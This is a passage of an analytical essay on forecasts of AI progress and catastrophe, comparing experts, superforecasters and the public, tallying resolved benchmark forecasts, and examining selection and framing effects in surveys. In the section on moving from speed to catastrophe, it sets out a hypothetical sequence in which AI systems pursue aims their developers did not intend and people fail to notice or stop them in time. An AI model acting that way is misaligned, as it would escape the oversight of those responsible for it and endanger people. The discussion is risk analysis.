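| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

AI's progress surprised both groups, and it surprised the superforecasters more. If the four results were independent, their ratios could be multiplied, and together the results would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But they are not independent, because rapid improvement in large language models lies behind all of them. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they support a likelihood ratio of two to four. The experts had the better picture of near-term AI, but the evidence for that is weaker than four independent results would be.

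The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did, but they were not more accurate overall, partly because they did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, so discounting specialists' enthusiasm made forecasts more accurate for hydrogen, though it made them less accurate for AI.

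Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

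That success doesn't carry over to forecasts of extinction, where there is no trend to extrapolate. A rule that predicts no change will forecast human survival for every date, and it will be right unless and until extinction happens, so we can't use its record to estimate how likely extinction is.

### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025 the institute began asking a larger group questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions, with detailed rules for deciding the answers. The institute pays prizes for accuracy, and its scoring rules give people the best expected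 score when they report what they really believe.

The experts generally expected faster progress than the public. Murphy and colleagues looked at 68 forecasts where a higher or lower figure clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

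Forecasts by experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, while superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. In one of the largest gaps, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. Superforecasters were more optimistic about medicine, expecting AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

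In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel, thought one reason for the gap on cars was that he gave more weight than the experts to regulation and physical obstacles. He compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because its abilities grow faster than companies can put them to use. Many superforecasters had reasoned similarly in 2022.

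The experts' fields made almost no difference to their forecasts. When Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers with one another, they found significant differences in 7.8% of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 5%. So in 2025 neither a person's profession nor their forecasting record was much help in predicting how fast they expected AI to advance. The tournament's eightfold gap in extinction forecasts was far larger than most of these differences. The panel's first three waves included no question about the probability of catastrophe, so they can't show whether that gap has narrowed.

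### Forecasts that events overtook

FrontierMath is a test of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When the panel first forecast scores on it, the best AI model had solved 19%. The median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI therefore passed the median expert's forecast more than four years early.

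Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a separate survey of predictions for 2025. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on several other tests, though it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. A small error in the assumed rate of progress has little effect on a one-year forecast but a very large effect on a five-year one. If forecasts of a test score can go this wrong over five years, a difference between 0.38% and 3% for an event in 2100 is probably weak evidence of who has measured the danger more precisely.

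The panel's forecasts of programming ability proved wrong even sooner. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three of those problems between them. The model's real advance was therefore smaller than the jump in the score, but it still reached the level forecast for 2030 five years early.

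A question about the Millennium Prize Problems is harder to judge. These are seven mathematics problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved one when the panel made its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures, but experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

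AI solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. On a plain reading, an event the median expert gave a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027 had happened twice by the end of 2026.

But the panel answered a narrower question. Under the terms that Murphy and colleagues published, the answer is "Yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that someone has found a solution and most of a group of five mathematicians agree that AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, and in the one earlier case more than seven years passed between publication and the prize. So the 2027 question will probably resolve as "No", and the 2030 question might too. A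 sceptic who gave 1% for 2027 could win a prize for accuracy although AI had already solved two of the problems.

The 20% for 2030 therefore combines the chance that AI would find a solution with the chance that the Clay Institute would accept it in time. Someone who put the first at 50% and the second at 40% would also have answered 20%. Mayland noticed the two-year rule and cut his forecast for 2027 to 2%, while giving 40% for 2030. Most of the experts seem not to have applied the rule strictly. A solution accepted by the end of 2027 would have had to appear by the end of 2025, only a few months after the survey, so anyone who took the rule into account had little reason to say 10% for 2027. For most of them, 20% by 2030 was probably close to a forecast of whether AI would find a solution, and it was too low.

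Researchers asked without such conditions had been even further off. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a new AI Impacts survey in December 2024, and that their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

### How the panel changed its mind

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first wave, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Participants answered on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times and adds some new questions.

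| Wave 8, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level of impact, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected level of impact, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median forecast of the longest task AI can do by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
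| Expect AI to affect the US positively over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The tasks in the table come from METR's tests. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and a model has to succeed 80% of the time.

The superforecasters raised their expectations by about twice as much as the experts (0.39 versus 0.20), which halved the gap between the two groups. On software tasks, they now expected faster progress than the experts. But the forecasts for the end of 2026 soon began to look too low. The longest task AI could do was 1.5 hours long when the survey opened, and before it closed METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

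The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel's experts would agree that AGI existed. AGI was defined here as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The two sets of forecasts are only roughly comparable because the definitions and many of the people differ, but the superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than the experts.

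Expecting faster progress did not make the superforecasters gloomier than the experts about AI's effects. Of the three groups, they were the most likely to expect AI to be good for the country and the least likely to think it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (51%, compared with 68% of experts and 67% of the public).

### Who missed by most

Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually happened within six to eighteen. He also reported his own errors, including a forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end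 of 2026. That was more than most people expected, but AI had passed it by the end of 2025.

Forecasts of revenue followed the same pattern. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Their errors were mainly about what AI could do and how much people would pay for it.

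Todd gave two reasons for his mistakes, and both probably apply to others. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small. A score that keeps doubling at a steady rate will go from 2% to 4% and later from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can be a sign of a large one to come.

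His ranking comes from reviewing forecasts he selected, and it is less rigorous than the institute's scoring. Company leaders also have an advantage in such a comparison because their public statements are loose. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Nobody could score that the way they could score a forecast of 75% on FrontierMath, and Murphy and colleagues said they couldn't compare such claims directly with the panel's answers. The ranking of superforecasters below experts is better supported, because the tournament's four AI results agree with it. But it covers forecasts made up to 2025, and the superforecasters had largely caught up by spring 2026.

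### From speed to catastrophe

The argument from forecasting depends on accurate forecasters having better judgement about catastrophe. The tournament offers a direct test, since the same people forecast both long-term risks and questions that have since been resolved. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk, whether from AI or other dangers. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest. Those who did best at reciprocal scoring, however, had given lower estimates of risk.

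This is a weak test. With 169 participants, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 is hard to tell from zero, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which makes any real link look smaller. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. The result still undermines the claim that good forecasters in general see little to worry about, since the tournament's best short-range forecasters had no shared view.

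A believer in the danger could reply that the relevant record is the one on AI, where the more worried group did better. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops very quickly and which has one ending where AI kills nearly everyone, also did well. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. To see how much this should count, it helps to set out the steps by which AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe:

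1. AI systems come to match or exceed people at most intellectual work.
2. Companies and governments give these systems enough freedom and power to do enormous harm.
3. Some of the systems pursue aims that their developers didn't intend.
4. People fail to notice this, or to stop the systems, in time.
5. The result is the death of a large part of humanity, or of nearly everyone.

Almost all the resolved forecasts about AI bear on step 1. Forecasts of how much people use AI bear on a small part of step 2. Todd found that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But using a chatbot to draft a report is very different from giving AI control of a power grid. None of the scored forecasts tests steps 3, 4 or 5. If a catastrophe came from people using AI as a weapon, human intentions would replace step 3, and the resolved forecasts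 would still mostly bear on step 1.

The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. So if someone underestimated only step 1, there is a limit to how much correcting that can raise the total. Ruth, the pharmacist, puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a hundred thousand. If she had thought step 1 had a one in ten chance and now thinks it certain, her figure should rise tenfold, to one in ten thousand. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster already give AGI an 80% chance this century, so becoming certain of it would raise their estimates of catastrophe by only a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

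That calculation leaves the later steps unchanged, which may be wrong. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2050, researchers have twenty fewer years to learn how to control it, and governments have less time to write and enforce rules. Many superforecasters had expected regulators to act once AI became dangerous, and fast progress makes that less likely to happen in time. This is the best reason to think their mistakes about speed should raise their estimates of catastrophe by more than step 1 alone would, though no forecast scored so far shows how much more.

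Superforecasters may have given low probabilities to both olympiad gold and extinction because they assume that dramatic change usually doesn't happen. If so, their mistake about olympiad gold is some evidence against their judgement on extinction. But the same assumption led them to better forecasts than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture, and a benchmark score is very different from the death of nearly everyone. Doubting their low figure for extinction also doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right, since the experts gave olympiad gold only 8.6%.

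The gap between the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe stayed wide in 2022 even when both assumed that AGI had arrived, so most of their disagreement was not about how fast AI would advance. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* similarly attributes most of the disagreement among experts to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to beliefs about how soon it will come. People can therefore come to agree about dates, as the panel largely has, and still disagree about consequences.

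The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been more accurate than the superforecasters about step 1, by a wider margin than on any of the four earlier results, but it will still be unknown whether people can control such a system.

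## Selection effects: who becomes an expert and who answers

Experts and superforecasters might disagree about catastrophe because one group understands something the other doesn't, or because different kinds of people end up in each group. The second explanation is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who is in a sample rather than from anything its members learned. In surveys of opinion about AI, selection effects can arise in five ways.

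| Route | How it works | Which way it pushes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | People take up a field because of what they already believe about it | Towards the beliefs that attract people, such as worry in AI safety and enthusiasm in AI as a whole |
| Exit | People leave a field because of what they have come to believe | Away from the views of those who leave |
| Invitation | Researchers invite people from a list that covers some experts and misses others | Towards the views most common on the list |
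| Reply | Some of the people invited answer and others don't | Towards the views of whoever is keener to answer |
| Publicity | Journalists and readers pass on some estimates more than others | Towards startling estimates, which are usually high ones |

Who enters and leaves the field affects who the experts are, so even a survey that reached every expert would reflect these selection effects. Who is invited and who replies affects which experts a pollster hears from, and publicity affects which ones everyone else hears from. Survey researchers call the error that comes from who replies non-response bias.

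### Entering a field because of a belief

Suppose that 1,000 researchers all know the same amount about AI, and that 100 of them worry that it will cause a catastrophe. Half of the worried researchers (50) go into AI safety research, as do 5% of the other 900 (45). Then 50 of the 95 safety researchers are worried (53%), compared with 50 of the other 905 researchers (5.5%).

Nobody in the example learned anything or changed their mind, yet a pollster who compared the two groups would find the safety researchers almost ten times as likely to be worried, and might conclude that studying the dangers makes people worry. The arithmetic is the same whether the 100 worried people were right or wrong.

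Field asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. Most of the safety researchers came from Field's own fellowship programme, and people seldom apply for such a fellowship unless they already think the subject matters, so selection into the field probably explains a good part of the gap. We can't tell how much from Field's data, because nobody recorded what the fellows believed before they took up the subject.

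Enthusiasm can draw people into AI as a whole in the same way. Suppose that of 1,000 science students, 200 are excited about AI, 600 have no strong view and 200 are worried. If 30% of the excited students, 10% of the undecided and 5% of the worried take jobs in AI, the field gains 60 excited, 60 undecided and 10 worried people. Excited people make up 20% of the students but 46% of the new AI workers, while the worried share falls from 20% to 8%. If both kinds of sorting happen, AI researchers will be calmer than the public and safety researchers will be more alarmed than their colleagues, as Pew and Field found.

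In Pew's surveys, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI. If the experts had started with the public's mix of views and never changed their minds, concerned people would have to be about one-sixth as likely as everyone else to end up in Pew's expert sample (odds of 51 to 49 becoming 15 to 85). That effect is strong but not absurd, since few people make a career of something they wish didn't exist. It is harder to believe for older researchers, who chose the field when most of the public had no view of it.

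Superforecasters are also a selected group, since they earned the title by forecasting short-run questions accurately in contests. Nothing dramatic happened on many of those questions, so the contests favoured people who habitually expect little change. That habit would lead to low forecasts of extinction, whether or not it is sound over longer periods.

### Pew's list and who answered it

Pew could find no list of American AI experts, so its researchers compiled one from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. McClain and colleagues name all the conferences. Some are large research meetings, such as NeurIPS. Two, FAccT and AIES, are for people who study fairness, ethics and AI's effects on society. Several are trade expositions or business summits, including the AI and Big Data Expo North America and the AI Summit New York, where many speakers have AI products to sell.

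People who speak at trade events are probably more enthusiastic about AI than average, and people who publish at FAccT are probably less so. The 15% therefore depends partly on the mix of conferences. If a fifth of the respondents came from trade events and only 5% of those were more concerned than excited, leaving out the trade events would raise the figure to 17.5%. Trade events may well have supplied less than a fifth of the respondents, because Pew could include every author of every paper at the research meetings but only the speakers at most of the others.

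The list also left out experts who neither publish nor speak at conferences, and everyone outside the United States. Answers can vary by region. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe.

Pew's researchers found email addresses for 7,933 of the 8,377 people on their list and invited them all, and 1,013 eligible people replied, about 13%. The first 600 invitations, sent in mid-August 2024, produced very few replies. Pew then waited for the academic year to begin, tested a $25 gift card on a further 400 people and adopted it for the rest, and rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic. A gift card makes the sample more typical by attracting people who don't much care about the subject,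 but an invitation that stresses the subject attracts people who do, whether they are hopeful or afraid.

Nobody knows what the 6,920 people who didn't reply think, but we can calculate how much they could change the result. About 152 of the 1,013 respondents were more concerned than excited. If none of the others were, the true figure for the whole list would be 152 ÷ 7,933, or about 2%. If all of them were, it would be (152 + 6,920) ÷ 7,933, or about 89%. Pew's 3.1-point margin of error for the experts is far narrower than these worst-case bounds because it allows only for chance. McClain and colleagues accordingly describe the answers as "only representative of the views of experts who responded".

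The truth is unlikely to be near either end, because the people who didn't reply would have to be almost unanimous on a question that divided those who did. Most people ignore a survey for dull reasons, such as a full inbox or a summer holiday. Pew's difficulties in August suggest as much, since opinions about AI don't change with the academic calendar. Less extreme assumptions give a more useful range:

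| Share of non-respondents more concerned than excited | Share of Pew's whole list |
|---|---|
| 7.5% (half the respondents' rate) | 8% |
| 15% (the same rate) | 15% |
| 30% (twice the rate) | 28% |
| 56% (almost four times the rate) | 51%, the same as the public |

For the experts to be as concerned as the public, those who didn't reply would have to be almost four times as likely to be concerned as those who did. The gap between experts and the public is therefore very probably real, though its size is uncertain.

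Nonresponse may also have skewed the public's 51%. In August 2024, 91% of the members of Pew's standing panel who received the questions answered them. But many people had earlier refused to join the panel or had dropped out of it, and counting them brings the response rate down to 3%, well below the experts' 13%. Pew's weighting corrects for part of this, but not for differences in attitude between people of the same age and education who are more and less willing to answer surveys. Pew couldn't weight the experts at all, because there is no census of AI experts to match.

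### What AI Impacts checked

Grace and colleagues had a similar response rate from a much larger list. They collected about 21,800 names from six publications and conferences and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, which they consider normal for a survey sent to so many people.

The survey's organisers took more care than Pew to hide the subject. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on extinction would have no special reason to take part. The organisers also offered $50 for a survey they expected to take about 16 minutes, after the reward had raised the response rate in a trial. But the emails linked to earlier surveys in the series and named some of the organisers, and anyone who looked them up would have found headlines about extinction.

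The team then compared a random 369 people who had answered with 589 who hadn't, using public information about their careers. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and women were 66% as likely. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. The team found no sign of a strong bias, and these differences shouldn't matter much. People in industry and in universities gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Women were only about one in ten of the researchers. In Pew's expert sample, women were 27 points less likely than men to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country. If the gap were that large here, women's low response rate would shift an overall percentage by only about a point.

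However, respondents and non-respondents with similar careers may still have different opinions. Two professors of the same age with the same number of citations may differ in whether an email about the future of AI interests them. What people did after starting the survey is better evidence. Respondents could skip nearly every question, yet on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. If many people had found the questions about catastrophe silly, or had taken part only to answer those, more of them would have skipped questions. This is little evidence about the 85% who never began.

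Selection can also happen within a sample. The researchers who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 9%. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about a subject because it already worries them.

### How the tournament found its experts

Pew and AI Impacts wrote to everyone on a list, while the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament asked for applications. AI experts therefore took part in the tournament only if they had heard about it and were willing to spend months forecasting existential risks. The organisers found experts hard to recruit and cautioned that those who signed up were not representative of their fields.

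About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many regard AI as one of the greatest dangers facing humanity.

The AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.1% to near certainty. Their median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a rough calculation, suppose that 42% of the AI experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that they gave the highest 42% of the answers. The median of the remaining experts would then be the answer 29% of the way up the whole group, about 0.7%, or roughly twice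 the superforecasters' figure. So ties to effective altruism could account for most of the gap, but only in this extreme case. The real effect must be smaller, since some attenders surely gave low answers. However, the 42% covers experts in every field, and the proportion among AI experts might be higher.

The calculation assumes that attending meetups raised experts' estimates, but some experts may have attended because their work had already alarmed them. The movement's influence also doesn't explain the nuclear war forecasts well. One reader of the announcement expected effective altruists to give low figures for nuclear extinction, since Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over roughly a century. The nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone.

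Another reader suggested that the tournament selected for personality. Superforecasters already think of themselves as people who enter forecasting contests, so joining was an ordinary choice for them. It was a strange choice for a working scientist, and the scientists who joined may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The higher drop-out rate among experts fits this, since people are more likely to reconsider an odd decision. The reader proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields who would give up just as much time. No one has reported doing either. One participant replied that he had kept going because he had made a commitment, cared about forecasting and wanted the prize money, reasons that could apply equally to a sceptic.

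### People who left in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, had joined Anthropic four months before resigning, and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join the independent testers at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person.

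In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies as well and work elsewhere, for example at LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he founded in Montreal (Bengio, 2026). The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so people who leave will have somewhere to go. Bengio granted that there are real reasons to stay, because insiders have information and resources that the public lacks.

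If worried staff leave AI companies at a higher rate than their colleagues, a later survey of company staff can show less worry even if nobody has become calmer. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are worried. Within a year, a quarter of the worried researchers (50 people) and 5% of the others (40 people) leave. The worried share falls from 20% to 16.5%, or 150 of the remaining 910. Departures could also hide a real rise in worry. If 30 of the remaining calm researchers became alarmed in the same year, the share would be 180 out of 910, or 19.8%, and a survey would show almost no change.

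Staff at the organisations that the leavers join would look more worried, since 50 of the 90 of them (56%) are worried. A newspaper that polled both places might report that the views of two expert communities were diverging, even though people had only changed employers.

Whether a survey still reaches people who change jobs depends on how it chooses whom to invite. Grace and colleagues invite people based on their publications, so a researcher who moves from a company to a non-profit and keeps publishing stays on their list. A poll of current employees would exclude her once she resigned. Similarly, if the July 2026 statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed were repeated in 2027, it could attract fewer signatures partly because some of the original signatories had left those companies.

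So far, departures have probably had little effect on the share of staff who are worried. If 20 worried people left a staff of 2,000 that included 400 worried ones, the share would fall only from 20% to 19.2%. Many worried people also stay, so staying is not always a sign of confidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed Coxon's view, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In remarks that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who think things may well spiral out of control but keep their heads down and try to make their own work safe.

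Departures can also make a field look more united in its alarm, because a safety researcher who comes to think the danger is overblown has little reason to keep studying it. Her departure is less likely than Coxon's to make the news.

### Whose estimates people hear

More than 100 million views is a larger audience than any survey of researchers has had. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported these as 100 million people, though one person can account for several views. Reporters have nothing to write about when a researcher thinks the risk is small and goes to work as usual.

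Someone who learns about expert opinion from the news, as Ruth the pharmacist does, hears mostly from people who have resigned, signed a statement or given a startlingly high or low estimate. To show how far experts disagree, Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero. Neither is near the median researcher's 5%, and a reader who knew only those two estimates might think experts were split into two camps with nobody in between. Company leaders can get publicity in other ways, and what they say is often hopeful.

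Publicity can also make a common view seem rare. CBS News treated it as news that an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. More than a third of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had already given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The estimate was striking mainly because few people outside the field knew how common such estimates were among researchers.

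### Selection among arguments

A reader could avoid all five routes by judging the arguments and ignoring who believes what. Some forecasters who put the chance of catastrophe at around 10% think selection would still be a problem, because arguments are selected too.

Some people argue that those who find the case for catastrophe convincing may spend years developing it, and may find an employer who pays for that, while those who find it absurd do something else. After twenty years, on this argument, the worried side has long books, careful replies to every common objection and people who know those replies by heart, and the sceptics have some editorials and the occasional essay. A newcomer who compares the two will usually find the worried side more convincing, whether or not it is right.

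Suppose there are 20 good considerations on each side of the question, and the worried side has found 15 while the sceptics have found 4. A fair-minded reader who counts them will think the worried side has the stronger case, even though the full evidence is balanced. She has judged what she read correctly. The bias comes from the 16 sceptical arguments that nobody has worked out.

The forecasters compare this with religious apologetics, where believers write far more in defence of a doctrine than unbelievers write against it. But they admit that the imbalance doesn't show which side is right. Evolution is true, and biologists who defend it have also built up detailed answers to nearly every creationist objection.

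One reply is that the imbalance matters less as a debate gets older, because the thousandth argument on a subject is much less likely to change the conclusion than the tenth. In the example, once the worried side has found all 20 of its arguments, more effort gains it nothing, and the gap can only shrink as the sceptics find more of theirs. People have argued about dangerous AI for decades, so someone would probably have found a decisive objection by now if one existed. This reply is weaker for arguments about current systems, which work quite differently from the ones early writers imagined.

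Defenders of high estimates also say that they look for flaws in their own case, and some have published lists of reasons for hope. Critics answer that one such list does little to balance hundreds of pages arguing for catastrophe, written by people whose job is to explain the danger. The defenders reply that this standard is impossible to meet, because critics accuse them of filtering the evidence when they publish mostly arguments for catastrophe, but would doubt that they believed their own estimates if they published as many arguments for hope.

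Another reply is that selection works the other way outside this small community. To most people the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction, so a person who takes it seriously risks ridicule, and some people drop the subject before they have thought it through. Both effects can occur together, with worried people gathering in a few places while others avoid the subject.

The tournament partly corrected the imbalance in effort, because the organisers paid people who doubted the danger to write down why. The superforecasters' argument about survivors in the Sahara, for example, had seldom been stated so fully. In the smaller project that followed, the sceptics barely changed their estimates after long study, so their low estimates weren't simply due to never having studied the case for danger. But even 100 hours of study is very little compared with a career.

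## Framing effects: how the question changes the answer

Selection effects depend on who answers a survey, but the same person can also give very different answers to questions that seem to ask the same thing. This is a framing effect if the difference comes from the wording or format of the question and not from anything the person has learned. A framing effect that moved everyone's answers equally would leave experts, superforecasters and the public in the same order, but one that mainly affected people unused to small probabilities could create a gap between groups with similar beliefs.

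### Outcomes, scales and vivid details

Similar wordings can lead people to picture different events. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and the dates should be close. The word "occupations" may have made some respondents think of physical work that "tasks" did not bring to mind. Others may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Those asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other workers one by one, which may have made full automation seem harder.

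Even an exact definition doesn't ensure that people picture the right event. The organisers of the 2022 tournament, known as the XPT, counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, which means the death of about 99.99994% of humanity. A commenter on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) suspected that many forecasters had instead estimated the chance of losing between 99% and 99.99% of humanity, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive.

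The numbers in a question can also affect what people consider a reasonable answer. For the forecasts about tasks, Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked how likely the machines were to exist by each. They gave the other half three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years each would take. The even-chance point was 34 years away for people who saw dates and 17 for people who saw probabilities. A list that runs to 50 years may make distant dates seem normal. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and their 2047 forecast depends partly on that choice.

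A question can also make a possibility vivid. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but they tend to overestimate its chance when asked to think about it. Detail can add to this. In a well-known experiment, some people estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, while others estimated the chance of that break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The blog post *odds guessing experiment* (2008) gives the typical answers as 0.14% and 0.47%. People judged the more detailed story more than three times as likely, but it can't be more likely, because every future with both events also includes the break in relations.

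### Researchers' answers to three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency among AI researchers. They randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
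| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The question about control covers only one of the ways AI advances could cause human extinction. Another is a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Answers to the control question should therefore be no higher than answers to the question about AI advances in general, but they were. Chance would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than 1% of the time, and the gap ran the same way in 2022 (15.7% for AI advances in general and 20.5% for loss of control). The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the difference, because people like round numbers and a small change in the mix of answers can move the median that far.

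The Poland experiment suggests one explanation. Someone who reads "future AI advances" has to think of ways those advances could cause extinction, while the phrase "inability to control" supplies one. Some respondents may also have misread the question about control as asking how likely extinction would be if people lost control, which would justify a higher estimate. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers.

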